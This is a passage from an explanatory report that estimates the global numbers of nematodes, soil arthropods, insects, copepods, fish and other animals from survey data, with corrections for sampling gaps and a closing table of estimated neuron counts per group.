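The size of the correction depends on how widely the sites scatter around the line, and they scatter a great deal. The test statistics published with the curves imply that depth explains only about 4% of the variation in Rex and colleagues' meiofauna counts, once latitude and longitude are accounted for. For Wei and colleagues the share is about 14%. If the sampled depths had a standard deviation of around 1,500 m, a typical site lies a factor of three above or below the line. For a bell-shaped spread of logarithms,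 the true average is then about 1.8 times the value on the line:

e^((ln 3)² / 2) ≈ 1.8

This correction would raise the two totals to about 1.7 × 10^20 and 1.4 × 10^20. It is rough because some of the scatter comes from differences between laboratories.

The Antarctic stations are an example of the scatter. At 500 m the curves give 410,000 to 470,000 meiofauna per square metre, but Hauquier and colleagues found 3.0 to 7.2 million. They noted that nematode densities there were higher than in other parts of the world. *Structured machine learning modeling to support conservation of deep‐sea benthic biodiversity* reports averages from about 30,000 to 2.6 million meiofauna per square metre in the Santos Basin off Brazil, with the highest on the continental shelf.

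The mass of the animals can be used to partly check the total. Wei and colleagues estimated that all life on the seabed contains 110 million tonnes of carbon, of which meiofauna account for 12.9%, or 14 million tonnes. In their data, an average meiofaunal animal contains about 0.24 micrograms of carbon in shallow water and 0.12 at 4,400 m. Dividing the mass by these two figures gives 6 × 10^19 to 1.2 × 10^20 animals. The check is not independent, because it uses the same database. Mass is also hard to measure in creatures this small, partly because worms vary so much in shape, as Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated morphometric analysis and biomass estimation of marine nematodes*.

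### Does 10^21 contradict these totals?

The best-known figure for the world's nematodes is ten times higher. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, put the number at 10^21. If all of those worms lived in the sea, the average density would have to be:

10^21 ÷ (3.6 × 10^14 m²) ≈ 2.8 million per m²

For that total to be right, every square metre of the seabed, including the abyssal plains, would have to hold as many nematodes as the less populated of the Antarctic stations. Neither curve gives a density close to that at any depth. Ray's total requires only 250,000 per square metre, which is an ordinary density for the deep sea.

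However, Bar-On and colleagues' figure of 10^21 is for all nematodes, not just marine ones. Their summary table, which Reducing Suffering reproduces, splits arthropods into land and sea but has a single row for nematodes. They also rounded every number in the table to the nearest power of ten, so 10^21 stands for anything from about 3 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21. The census of surface soils found 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, which would round to 10^21 even if no marine nematodes were counted.

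The estimate of 10^21 nematodes probably comes from dividing their total mass by a typical body mass. The abundance section of Bar-On and colleagues' supplement has headings for molluscs, fish, arthropods and several other groups but not for nematodes, which suggests that they used a general method. They put the mass of all nematodes at 0.02 billion tonnes of carbon. For 10^21 worms, that is 0.02 micrograms each, a sixth of Wei and colleagues' average for meiofauna at 4,400 m. At 0.12 micrograms each, the same mass would make only 1.7 × 10^20 worms. The real gap may be smaller, because the meiofauna average includes other animals and the nematode total includes those in soil. Either way, the 10^21 estimate is weak evidence about the sea, and counts from cores are a better guide.

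### How little of the deep seabed anyone has sampled

About 91% of the seabed is deeper than 400 m, according to Bik and colleagues. They compared the genes of deep-sea nematodes from several oceans, using cores with a combined area of 785 cm², a little more than a sheet of A4 paper. Worldwide counts also cover little of the seabed. Hauquier and colleagues counted the animals in three cores per station, which together covered about 77 cm². If each of Wei and colleagues' 1,148 meiofauna counts represents a similar area, together they cover about 9 m², the size of a small bedroom.

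The samples also cluster near the institutions that took them. Rex and colleagues had good coverage of the Atlantic and its neighbouring seas, but very little coverage of the western South Atlantic and much of the Indo-Pacific, particularly in the Southern Hemisphere. They described most of those regions as unexplored. Wei and colleagues could not make predictions for the northernmost Arctic Ocean and parts of the Antarctic coast, because permanent sea ice hides the water from the satellite they relied on.

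This may matter less for the abyssal plains than for the richer regions. The plains are dark, cold and short of food everywhere, so a few hundred cores can give a decent idea of the average. Polar shelves are harder to judge, and a few unusually rich regions could add substantially to the total. Latitudes above 60° include 13.4% of the ocean's area. If the seabed there had 3 million nematodes per square metre throughout, it would contain 1.4 × 10^20, more than either curve gives for the whole world. That figure is too high, because much of the polar seabed is deep.

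The laboratories also miss some worms, because the smallest pass through the coarser meshes (the studies in both databases used meshes of 20 to 74 micrometres) and a 5 cm core doesn't reach those living deeper. The losses are probably smaller than in soil, where most counts were made with the Baermann funnel instead of flotation.

### Lakes and parasites

Fresh water adds few nematodes to the total. Reducing Suffering gives the combined area of the world's lakes, excluding the Caspian Sea, as about 5 million km², or 5 × 10^12 m². Even at 5 million nematodes per square metre, close to the densest Antarctic station, lakebeds would have 2.5 × 10^19. At a more typical density of 1 million per square metre, they would have 5 × 10^18, about 1% of the count for surface soils.

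Nobody seems to have counted the nematodes that live inside other animals, and Ray left them out. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that there are 10^15 fish, so a thousand worms in each would make 10^18. They also estimate that there are 10^18 arthropods on land, and one worm in each would add another 10^18. Parasitic nematodes could be about as numerous as the free-living ones in the seabed only if most of the sea's roughly 10^20 arthropods carried one, but those are mostly crustaceans not much bigger than a nematode.

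### A range for the sea

The two curves average 8.4 × 10^19 meiofauna. For a best guess, suppose that the correction for scatter is 1.8, that nine-tenths of the animals are nematodes, and that the laboratories missed enough worms to add a fifth:

8.4 × 10^19 × 1.8 × 0.9 × 1.2 ≈ 1.6 × 10^20

For a low estimate, take Wei and colleagues' curve as it stands, with no correction for scatter or missed worms, and suppose that 85% of the animals are nematodes:

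7.5 × 10^19 × 0.85 ≈ 6 × 10^19

For a high estimate, start from Rex and colleagues' curve, correct it for scatter, suppose that 95% are nematodes, add 10^20 worms for rich shelves and polar seas that the samples underrepresent, and raise the result by half for missed worms:

(9.3 × 10^19 × 1.8 × 0.95 + 10^20) × 1.5 ≈ 4 × 10^20

The upper end of the seabed range slightly overlaps the range for soil, 3 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21, so the sea could have more nematodes than the land. If the best guesses are right, it has about a seventh as many, with an average of around 450,000 per square metre of seabed, compared with more than 8 million per square metre of ice-free land.

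## How many insects, mites and springtails live on land?

The most commonly cited estimate of the number of insects alive at any moment is 10^18. It comes from a 1960 article by the British entomologist C. B. Williams, who calculated it from the soil of a single research station, Rothamsted, in southeast England.

Reducing Suffering quotes the calculation. Researchers at Rothamsted had repeatedly extracted insects from the top few inches of soil. As their technique improved, the count went up from 20 million insects per acre to between 200 and 400 million. An acre is about 40 million cm², so the later counts come to 5 to 10 insects per cm². Multiplying by the area of the world's land gives:

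(5 to 10 per cm²) × (1.3 × 10^18 cm²) ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^19 insects

Williams put this at about 8 × 10^18. He thought it might be too high because Greenland and the sub-Arctic are so large and cold. He also lacked good counts from the tropics, deserts and above the ground. He judged the total unlikely to be below 10^17 or above 10^19, and took 10^18, the logarithmic midpoint, as a "working hypothesis".

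Later writers mostly left out the word "hypothesis". *Estimated number of insects on earth at a given moment*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, takes 10^18 from a 1994 book by the ant specialists Bert Hölldobler and Edward Wilson, who took it from Williams. According to Reducing Suffering, Bar-On and colleagues also relied on Williams for the 10^18 land arthropods in their 2018 table. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) points out that Williams trusted the estimate only to within two orders of magnitude.

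### What Williams was counting

The Rothamsted density works out at 50,000 to 100,000 "insects" per square metre, which is far too many for ants, beetles and fly larvae. The largest survey of land arthropods so far, *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), found that everything other than mites and springtails averages at most a few thousand per square metre. Mites (tiny relatives of spiders) and springtails do reach the Rothamsted density. A wet forest in British Columbia had 38,600 to 189,000 mites and 34,800 to 140,300 springtails per square metre, according to *Terrestrial crustaceans (Arthropoda, Crustacea)*.

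Williams almost certainly included springtails. Entomologists used to class them as insects, and he named them among the groups where the largest numbers probably occur. Mites have never counted as insects, but Tomasik thinks Williams's total is too high to have excluded them. The early Rothamsted count of 20 million per acre is only about 5,000 per square metre, so the technique used then may have caught mainly the larger animals.

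### Heat, fog and traps

Soil ecologists usually extract mites and springtails with a Tullgren or Berlese funnel. A technician puts a core of soil on a mesh above the funnel, under a lamp. The lamp warms and dries the soil from the top, so the animals move down and fall through the mesh into a jar of preservative. Like the Baermann funnel for nematodes, this catches only animals that can move, so it misses eggs and anything dormant or dead. Larger animals are easier to pick out by hand.

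Counting ants and termites requires other methods because they live in colonies that are far apart. A few random cores will usually miss every nest, and a core that hits one gives a density estimate that is far too high.

In trees, the standard method is fogging. A machine blows a mist of insecticide into the crown, and sheets or trays below catch what falls. Some animals don't fall. Small hooks on a caterpillar's legs, for example, can hold it to the leaf after the poison takes effect. In low vegetation, ecologists use suction samplers, or put a trap over a patch of ground and remove the animals inside.

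Much of the data on insects can't be used to estimate a world total, because many studies report the catch per trap or per kilogram of leaves, not the number per square metre. Such counts are enough to follow a trend at one place. A pitfall trap, a cup sunk into the ground so that passing animals fall in, catches more ants when there are more of them, but also when they walk about more.

### About 10^19, nearly all of them tiny

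Rosenberg and colleagues collected about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites. They separated soil and leaf litter from above-ground habitats and divided the soil animals into mites, springtails, termites, ants and all others. For each group, they averaged the density across the sites in each biome, multiplied that average by the biome's area, and added up the results. A biome is a large region with one type of vegetation and climate, such as tundra or tropical forest. They treated farmland as a separate biome.

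They estimated that there are 1 × 10^19 soil arthropods, with a range of 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19. More than 95% are mites and springtails, and about two-thirds of those are mites. To estimate the uncertainty, the team redrew the sites at random many times and recalculated the averages. They then added up the low ends for every group and biome, and separately the high ends, as if all the errors went in the same direction. This widened the range by up to a factor of four, which leaves some room for errors common to many sites.

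A total of 10^19 animals works out to about 77,000 per square metre of ice-free land, in the middle of the Rothamsted range. The density in Williams's English soil was therefore close to the world average, and his figure of 8 × 10^18 was much closer to this total than the 10^18 he settled on. His worry about the sub-Arctic was also misplaced, because Rosenberg and colleagues found the highest densities in boreal forests, at about 200,000 per square metre, and the lowest in deserts, at about 1,000.

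A separate survey of springtails shows the same pattern. *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails* (Potapov, Guerra and colleagues, 2023) compiled 43,601 soil samples from 2,470 sites and extrapolated from them with a random forest, the method behind the nematode map. The median density was 131,422 springtails per square metre in tundra and 5,831 in tropical forests, and a dozen sites had more than a million per square metre. The estimated world total is about 2 × 10^18. Rosenberg and colleagues averaged by biome and got 3 × 10^18, with a range of 1 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^18.

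The agreement supports the extrapolation more than the laboratory work, since both teams used the same kinds of funnel. At Rothamsted, better technique raised the count ten- to twentyfold. Modern funnels surely do better than the first attempts there, but neither total includes a general correction for animals left behind in the soil. Potapov and colleagues also think they missed some springtails deep in thick organic layers. If the funnels recovered only half of the animals, the true total would be about 2 × 10^19, or 4 × 10^19 using the upper end of Rosenberg and colleagues' range.

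Soil nematodes number about 10^21, a hundred times as many as land arthropods. The arthropods can therefore match the worms' share of the evolution anchor only if each performs about a hundred times as much computation, which depends on how many neurons a mite or a springtail has. (Allowing one parasitic worm per land arthropod would now add 10^19 nematodes instead of 10^18, which is still only 1% of the number in soil.)

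### Why the count above ground is weaker

Rosenberg and colleagues had above-ground counts from only about 60 sites, compared with about 440 for soil. Tropical forests have the greatest mass of arthropods in their trees, but the team found only two studies there that covered the whole tree-dwelling community and reported its mass per area of forest floor.

They estimate that all above-ground arthropods have a total dry mass of 50 million tonnes, with a range of 20 to 100 million. As a check, they made generous allowances for local variation and for groups that fogging tends to miss, such as moths and grasshoppers, and got about 200 million. They got the same figure by applying the highest density measured outside an outbreak, 2.4 g per square metre, to all tropical, subtropical and temperate land. Even so, they did not rule out a higher total.

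This has little effect on the count of individuals, because animals above ground are much larger than mites. If their average dry weight is 0.84 mg, as it is for soil ants in the same data, 50 million tonnes would be 6 × 10^16 animals. If they weigh a tenth of that, there would be 6 × 10^17, still only 6% of the number in soil.

### Twenty quadrillion ants

Ants have the best worldwide count of any insects. Earlier figures were mostly guesses based on Williams's estimate of 10^18 insects. According to Fayle and Klimes, authors assumed that 1% or 10% of those insects were ants and got 10^16 or 10^17 ants. The first published estimate, 10^15 ants, came from a children's book of animal facts that credited unnamed scientists.

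Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, instead used field samples from 489 studies, 465 of ants on the ground and 24 of ants in trees. For the ground, they used only leaf-litter samples, because those cover a known area, and the extraction recovers 90 to 98% of the ants in the litter. They multiplied the average density in each biome by its area, which gave a total of 3 × 10^15 ants on the ground. The tree studies, which collected ants by fogging, added roughly another 1.4 × 10^15.

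Nearly all of these ants were out looking for food, while most of a colony stays in the nest. Published colony counts suggested that foragers make up about 22% of the workers, so the team divided by that share:

(3 × 10^15 + 1.4 × 10^15) ÷ 0.22 ≈ 2 × 10^16 ants

The stated error is 5 × 10^15, but the total is probably too low by more than that. It leaves out boreal forests, larvae, queens, and ants that live entirely underground. The division also assumes that all foragers are outside at once, which they never are.

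The largest undercount may be in trees. Fayle and Klimes compare two ways of fogging the same rainforest in Borneo. Fogging from the ground yielded an average of 40 ants per square metre, while a team that fogged every layer of the canopy got 806. The average across all the tropical studies in the census was 55. If all those studies missed ants on this scale, a fifteenfold correction would raise the number of ants foraging in trees to 2 × 10^16 and the total number of ants to 10^17. That is close to an upper limit, because the lowland forests of Borneo are unusually rich in ants.

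Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that 5 × 10^16 ants live outside trees, with a range from 1 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^16. The two estimates are compatible, and a total between 2 × 10^16 and 10^17 seems right.

### How many are true insects?

If mites and springtails make up 95% of the 10^19 soil arthropods, at most 5 × 10^17 are other arthropods. These include spiders, centipedes, millipedes and woodlice as well as insects, and perhaps a tenth of them are ants.

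Termites are probably more numerous than ants. *Termite Ecology in the First Two Decades of the 21st Century* gives densities of up to 10,000 per square metre, but these vary greatly between habitats, so it is safer to start from mass. Rosenberg and colleagues put the world's termites at about 100 million tonnes dry. If a termite weighs about as much as an ant, there are:

10^14 g ÷ (8.4 × 10^-4 g) ≈ 1.2 × 10^17 termites

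For a best guess at all insects, suppose that half of the remaining soil arthropods are insects and add 6 × 10^16 for those above ground:

2.5 × 10^17 + 6 × 10^16 ≈ 3 × 10^17

Counting only ants and termites gives a low estimate of about 10^17 insects. Counting all 5 × 10^17 of the remaining soil arthropods as insects, and using the lighter body weight for insects above ground, gives a high estimate of about 10^18. The old assumption that ants are 1 to 10% of insects, combined with the new count of 2 × 10^16 ants, gives a similar range of 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18, but those percentages were only guesses.

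| Group on land | Number alive | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mites | 6 × 10^18 | Rosenberg and colleagues' total and shares |
| Springtails | 2 to 3 × 10^18 | Potapov and colleagues; Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Termites | about 10^17 | mass divided by an ant's weight |
| Ants | 2 × 10^16 to 10^17 | Schultheiss and colleagues, with a correction for trees |
| All insects | 10^17 to 10^18 | the sums above |

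Williams's 10^18 is therefore about ten times too low for the animals he was counting and probably somewhat too high for insects in the modern sense. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 insects, each with the brain of a fruit fly. About that many arthropods live on land, but only about one in thirty is an insect.

Insects high in the air add almost nothing to the total. *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects* (Tielens, Stepanian and Kelly, 2025) used 140 American weather radars to count day-flying insects. It filtered out rain and birds, then converted the strength of the remaining echo into a number of insects by assuming they were about the size of an aphid or a small fly. On a typical summer day, about 10^14 insects are in the air over the contiguous United States, or roughly 12 per square metre of land. The same density over all the world's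 land would give fewer than 2 × 10^15 insects in the air, less than 1% of all insects.

### Seasons and outbreaks

Ecologists usually sample in seasons when the animals are abundant. Rosenberg and colleagues say their data lean towards these seasons, and Potapov and colleagues describe their springtail densities as yearly peaks. This probably inflates the totals, though not by much for springtails, since most of them survive the winter under the snow.

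But springtails under snow are not very active. Potapov and colleagues calculated that an individual in the tropics uses about 20 times as much energy as one in polar regions, enough to offset the much greater mass of springtails in the north. If nervous systems also slow down in the cold, counting individuals overstates northern animals' share of total computation.

An outbreak of locusts or caterpillars can multiply the local number of insects many times within a season, which can easily make a local survey unrepresentative. Outbreaks hardly change the world total, because they affect a small part of the land at any moment and the insects involved are large and therefore few compared with the mites in the soil below them.

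A single year's count can mislead even when the weather and season are comparable. *Asynchronous declines of native and exotic insect predators reduce pest suppression potential* (Bahlai and Landis, 2026) reports on 31 years of monitoring ladybirds on experimental farmland in Michigan. The total fell by 39%, but individual species had stable periods, recoveries and steep drops that lasted for years.

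### Have people already changed the number?

Some reported declines are very steep. Flying insects in a Colorado mountain meadow with little direct human influence fell by an average of 6.6% a year, or 72.4% over 20 years (OPB, *Insect populations drop even without direct human interference, a new study finds*, 2025). Traps in Germany recorded a 76% loss in the mass of flying insects over 27 years. Crocker (2026), in *Ecological dark matter*, cites the German result in a review of the evidence and gives the average decline on land as roughly 9% per decade.

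That average depends heavily on where people have looked. Science News reported that leaving North America out of a global analysis of insect trends led by Roel van Klink cuts the decline roughly in half, and that all of Africa contributed two datasets. Most insects live in the tropics, where hardly anyone has monitored them for long. Crocker warns against taking this lack of data as evidence that populations there are stable, since the few long tropical records mostly show declines too.

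The radar studies show less decline. Tielens and colleagues found no net decline over the United States between 2012 and 2021. Numbers rose in some regions and fell in others, and losses were greater where winters had warmed. Over Britain, according to the University of Leeds' *The flight of insects... and why weather radar may hold the clues*, daytime numbers held steady or rose in the south between 2014 and 2021, while night-flying insects declined. Radar covers far more ground than a set of traps, but it detects only insects that fly high, and these records are short.

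The radar records may also have started too late to show the largest declines. *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century* (Neff, Bollmann and colleagues, 2026) places the worst losses decades before those records begin. A region whose insects had collapsed by 1970 would look stable in them today.

A population that declines by 9% per decade takes about 240 years to fall to a tenth of its size. At the German rate this takes 44 years and at the Colorado rate 34, so a tenfold loss of flying insects within a human lifetime is possible in some places. A tenfold loss of all land arthropods is very unlikely, because so few of them fly. If insects had been four times as numerous before the modern declines, they would have numbered about 1.2 × 10^18, and the total for land arthropods would have been only about 9% higher than it is now.

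A tenfold change in that total would require a collapse of mites and springtails. Potapov and colleagues found no pronounced effect of farming or human population on springtail density worldwide, although one of their analyses suggested that farming may lower it by up to 40%. Studies of decline have hardly covered soil mites, the most numerous group. Even if people had halved the numbers of both mites and springtails, the count before farming would have been about 2 × 10^19, at the top of the range that Rosenberg and colleagues give for today.

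## Do plankton, fish and land vertebrates change the total?

Most of the world's arthropods live in the sea. Most of these are copepods, which are usually 0.5 to 2 mm long as adults and are probably the most numerous animals on Earth after nematodes. Fish and other vertebrates barely affect the count, but they could still matter to an estimate of computation because their nervous systems are much larger.

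### 10^18 copepods or 10^20?

Biologists count plankton by towing a net through the water. They multiply the area of the net's mouth by the distance towed to get the volume of water filtered, then divide the catch by that volume to get a density. To get a world total, they measure the density at several depths, multiply each density by the volume of sea at that depth, and add the results.

The most commonly quoted number of copepods is 10^18. Reducing Suffering lists it with a question mark and quotes a book that credits it to Schubel and Butman (1998). The ocean contains about 1.35 × 10^18 cubic metres of water, so 10^18 copepods would be less than one per cubic metre. The same page mentions a guess of 10^21, which assumes one copepod in every litre of the sea, including the deepest water.

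Ray added up net samples from different depths and also got about 10^18, or 1.16 × 10^18 animals between 0.25 and 10 mm long. But small copepods slip through the mesh. Ray cites a study in which nets with 200-micrometre holes caught only 7% of the animals, while the finest nets caught 99%. Most of the missing animals were larvae, juveniles and a genus of very small copepods. Correcting for this gives:

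1.16 × 10^18 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.6 × 10^19

Ray's own corrected figure is 8 × 10^18, about half of what these inputs imply.

Bar-On and colleagues' figure of 10^20 marine arthropods comes from mass instead of counts. Milo Lab's *Estimating the biomass of marine arthropods*, the published code behind the figure, starts from a database of plankton samples. For animals between 0.2 and 2 mm, the database yields a world total of 0.33 billion tonnes of carbon if the median sample at each depth is typical, and 0.59 billion if the mean is. The calculation takes the logarithmic midpoint, 0.44 billion. It then multiplies by 0.79, the arthropods' share of the DNA in seawater samples after excluding some fragile single-celled organisms that nets destroy. Most of the nets had 300-micrometre holes and caught only 62% of the mass that 200-micrometre nets would have caught, so the last step is to divide by that share:

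0.44 × 0.79 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.56 billion tonnes of carbon

Individual copepods in the literature contain between 0.15 and 100 micrograms of carbon. Milo Lab used the logarithmic midpoint of this range, about 4 micrograms:

5.6 × 10^14 g ÷ (4 × 10^-6 g) = 1.4 × 10^20 copepods

The last step is the weakest, because the midpoint between the lightest and heaviest recorded copepods may not be close to the average copepod in the sea, and a different average would change the total a lot. The mass itself is also uncertain by about a factor of ten.

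Even so, the mass is strong evidence against a count of 10^18 copepods. If that many held 0.56 billion tonnes of carbon, they would average 560 micrograms each, more than five times as much as the heaviest in the range. With 1.6 × 10^19 copepods the average would be 35 micrograms, which is possible but heavy for a population made up mostly of juveniles.

There is also a rough upper limit. In *From siphonophores to deep scattering layers*, Proud, Handegard and colleagues (2018) checked whether copepods could interfere with sonar surveys of fish. They assumed a million copepods under each square metre of open ocean, a density they called "preposterously high". That would be 3 × 10^20 in all. But they assumed the copepods were 2 mm long, and smaller ones could be more numerous. A range of 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 seems fair, with a best guess of about 5 × 10^19, five times the number of arthropods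 on land.

### Weighing fish with sound

Most of the world's fish, by weight, probably live in the mesopelagic zone, the dim water between about 200 and 1,000 m deep. Typical examples are lanternfish and bristlemouths, which are a few centimetres long. For decades the standard estimate of the total mass of mesopelagic fish was 1 billion tonnes, based on trawl catches. The estimate came with a warning that it was too low, and researchers have since observed these fish escaping from nets.

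An echosounder avoids this problem. It sends pulses of sound down from a ship and records the echoes from animals below. Irigoien, Klevjer and colleagues (2014), in *Large mesopelagic fishes biomass and trophic efficiency in the open ocean*, did this on a Spanish expedition that sailed around the world in 2010 and 2011. They found stronger echoes where algae at the surface grew faster. That let them use satellite measurements of algal growth to estimate the total echo from all the deep water between 40°N and 40°S. The mass of fish then follows from a division:

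mass of fish = total echo ÷ echo from one kilogram of fish

Acousticians measure the strength of an echo as an area. Proud and colleagues put the daytime echo from the world's mesopelagic zone at 6.0 × 10^9 m². In Irigoien and colleagues' list of published measurements and models, the median echo from a kilogram of fish is 8.3 × 10^-4 m². Together these give:

6.0 × 10^9 m² ÷ (8.3 × 10^-4 m²/kg) ≈ 7 × 10^12 kg, or 7 billion tonnes

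Irigoien and colleagues had a larger total echo and arrived at 11 to 15 billion tonnes, more than ten times the trawl estimate.

The echo from a kilogram of fish varies greatly. Most of the echo comes from gas in the swimbladder, the organ that keeps many fish afloat, and some mesopelagic fish have no gas in theirs. In Irigoien and colleagues' list, a 6 cm lanternfish (*Ceratoscopelus warmingii*) returns about 40 times as much sound with gas as without it. If many fish lack gas, the same echo implies a far greater mass of fish. Using the middle half of the values in the list, instead of just the median, widens the estimate to between 6 and 200 billion tonnes.

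Other errors make the estimate too high. A gas bladder about 1 mm long at a depth of 500 m resonates at the usual survey frequency of 38 kHz and can return ten times the normal echo or more, so a few small fish can be mistaken for many. Siphonophores, colonial relatives of jellyfish, also have gas-filled floats. According to Proud and colleagues, seven siphonophores with large floats under each square metre of sea could produce almost the entire echo. Nobody knows the worldwide density of siphonophores well enough to rule this out.

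Proud and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of three assumptions about which fish have gas in their swimbladders. They also varied the share of the echo from siphonophores, the size of the fish and several other unknowns. The median estimates of fish biomass were 3.8, 4.6 and 8.3 billion tonnes, and together the three interquartile ranges spanned 1.8 to 16 billion tonnes.

The food supply also leaves the total mass of mesopelagic fish uncertain. The sea can support 0.7 billion tonnes of them if each level of the food chain passes on 5% of the energy it receives, 3.4 billion tonnes at 10%, and 15.5 billion tonnes at 20%. Irigoien and colleagues argue that the old estimate of 1 billion tonnes could be right only if fish produced less than a tenth of the echo, or less than a fifth if nearly all were unusually strong reflectors. Proud and colleagues think siphonophores might well account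 for half of the echo or more, which would reduce the estimate for fish to a few billion tonnes.

The range has hardly narrowed since. Downie, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Sonophore enables autonomous observation of micronekton communities in the ocean twilight zone*, still give it as 1.8 to 16 billion tonnes. They propose to narrow it by attaching echosounders to floats that sink to 1,000 m and rise again. The instrument can distinguish individual animals at close range, and in a test off Tasmania it detected almost 7,000 per dive on average.

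### From tonnes to individual fish

The median weight of a fish in Proud and colleagues' simulations was 4.5 g. Dividing by it gives:

1.8 × 10^15 g ÷ 4.5 g = 4 × 10^14 fish

1.6 × 10^16 g ÷ 4.5 g ≈ 4 × 10^15 fish

The trawl estimate of 1 billion tonnes would give 2 × 10^14 fish. Bar-On and colleagues estimated 10^15. The Milo Lab code calculates that figure by dividing the geometric mean of the trawl and sonar estimates by the weight of a typical lanternfish.

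Reducing Suffering gives a wider range, from 10^13 to 10^15 or more. Even with the trawl estimate, 10^13 fish would have to average 100 g each, which is too heavy, since Ray estimated that even the species people catch for food average only 56 g. The upper end is harder to rule out, because 10 billion tonnes of bristlemouths, which Ray estimated weigh a third of a gram each, would be 3 × 10^16 individuals.

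*Bristlemouth dominance* (2019), an explainer from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, puts the number of bristlemouths in the quadrillions (10^15) and their density at roughly 1 to 12 per cubic metre, but these figures are incompatible. The mesopelagic zone holds about a fifth of the ocean's water, so even one bristlemouth per cubic metre would make 2.7 × 10^17 of them, weighing almost 90 billion tonnes. A total in the quadrillions is believable, but the density must be at least tens of times too high as an average for the whole zone.

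### Birds and other land vertebrates

Gaston and Blackburn (1997) used several methods to estimate that there are 200 to 400 billion birds. Gaston and colleagues (2003) used better data on bird densities in different landscapes and estimated 87 billion breeding birds, with a range of 39 to 134 billion. Reducing Suffering, which quotes both papers, points out that they measure different things. The later figure excludes seabirds and non-breeding birds, including the young of the year, so the total could still be around 200 billion.

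*Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) combined careful surveys of some species with birdwatchers' records of the rest, and gave each species a probability distribution instead of a single number. It estimated that there are 28 billion perching birds, 9.7 billion shorebirds and 3,000 kiwis. The median for all birds was 50 billion and the mean was 428 billion, according to Cosmos' *There are about 50 billion birds alive today*. The mean is much higher because each poorly known species has a small chance of being extremely numerous, which raises the mean far more than the median.

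Robinson and colleagues objected to the uncertainty and bias in these estimates. Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell (2022), in *Reply to Robinson et al*, accepted some of these objections and recommended using structured local surveys wherever they exist, but defended their method because nobody can carry out such surveys for every species. *Difficulties in summing log-normal distributions for abundance and potential solutions* raises a statistical problem, using the bird data to show that the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. With distributions this skewed, the median for all birds is higher than the sum of the species' medians, so even 50 billion may be somewhat high.

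Estimates for mammals are rougher. Reducing Suffering puts the number at 10^11 to 10^12. The upper end applies a ratio from British surveys, 2.25 wild mammals per bird, to the whole world. Such figures may be too high because ecologists tend to work where animals are plentiful. Venkateshan (2019) tried to correct for this and suggested 2.5 × 10^10.

The estimates for reptiles and amphibians each range from 10^11 to 10^14. The range is wide because the estimates use densities from a few tropical forests, and these densities vary greatly. One forest in southern India had about 10,000 reptiles per square kilometre, and one in Puerto Rico had 3.5 million.

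### All the animals together

The first three columns below give all the rounded figures for animals from Bar-On and colleagues' summary table, which also includes plants, fungi and microbes. The last column lists the other estimates.

| Group | Mass (billion tonnes of carbon) | Number alive | Other estimates of the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nematodes | 0.02 | 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^21 (best guesses for soil and seabed) |
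| Marine arthropods | 1 | 10^20 | 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 |
| Land arthropods | 0.2 | 10^18 | 10^19 (Rosenberg and colleagues) |
| Annelids, such as earthworms and bristle worms | 0.2 | 10^18 | |
| Molluscs | 0.2 | 10^18 | |
| Cnidarians, such as jellyfish and corals | 0.1 | 10^16 | 10^15 to 10^18 coral polyps alone |
| Fish | 0.7 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 |
| Wild birds | 0.002 | 10^11 | 5 × 10^10 to 4 × 10^11 |
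| Livestock | 0.1 | 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^10 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 10^10 | 8 × 10^9 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | not given | 2.5 × 10^10 to 10^12 |
| All animals | 2 | 10^21 | |

Nematodes make up about 1% of the mass and almost all of the individuals. The table has no row for reptiles or amphibians, which are too few to change the total. It also omits rotifers and gastrotrichs, microscopic animals that live in water and wet sediment. Reducing Suffering's very rough figures for them add up to about 3 × 10^19. With these included, nematodes are about 93% of all animals. If copepods number 3 × 10^20, the upper limit, the nematodes' share drops to a little under 80%, close to the popular claim that four out of five animals are nematodes.

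### Counting neurons instead of animals

A neuron-weighted count needs a typical number of neurons for each group, but good figures exist for very few small animals. Nematodes are the easiest group to estimate because *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is about 1 mm long, a fairly normal length for a nematode.

For springtails, Ray used Tomasik's figure of 5,800 neurons, which scales down a fruit fly's count in proportion to body size. Mites probably have fewer. Reducing Suffering cites a measurement of a dust mite's brain as about 35 micrometres across, which gives a volume of about 22,000 cubic micrometres. If each neuron and its wiring filled a cube 3 micrometres wide, which is a guess, the brain would have room for about 800 neurons. Mites outnumber springtails two to one, so the average for the two groups is about 2,500.

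The figure for copepods is even less certain. Ray had a single count, from a personal communication, of 400 neurons in a copepod larva. Ray estimated that an adult has 728 by assuming that the number of neurons increases in proportion to length. But the larva in Ray's source was 55 micrometres (0.055 mm) long, and the calculation used 0.55 mm. With the right length, an adult 1 mm long would have about 7,300 neurons. The number of neurons may well not increase in proportion to length, and most copepods are not adults, so the table below uses 2,000.

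Ray gives a count of 5 million neurons for the zebrafish, which weighs about as much as a bristlemouth. In fish, brain mass rises more slowly than body mass. If it rises roughly with the two-thirds power of body mass, a 4.5 g fish has about six times as many neurons as a bristlemouth, or 30 million.

| Group | Number alive | Neurons per animal | Total neurons | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
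| Nematodes | 1.3 × 10^21 | 302 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 66% |
| Copepods | 5 × 10^19 | 2,000 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 17% |
| Insects and other larger land arthropods | 5 × 10^17 | 100,000 (fruit fly) | 5 × 10^22 | 8% |
| Fish | 10^15 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^22 | 5% |
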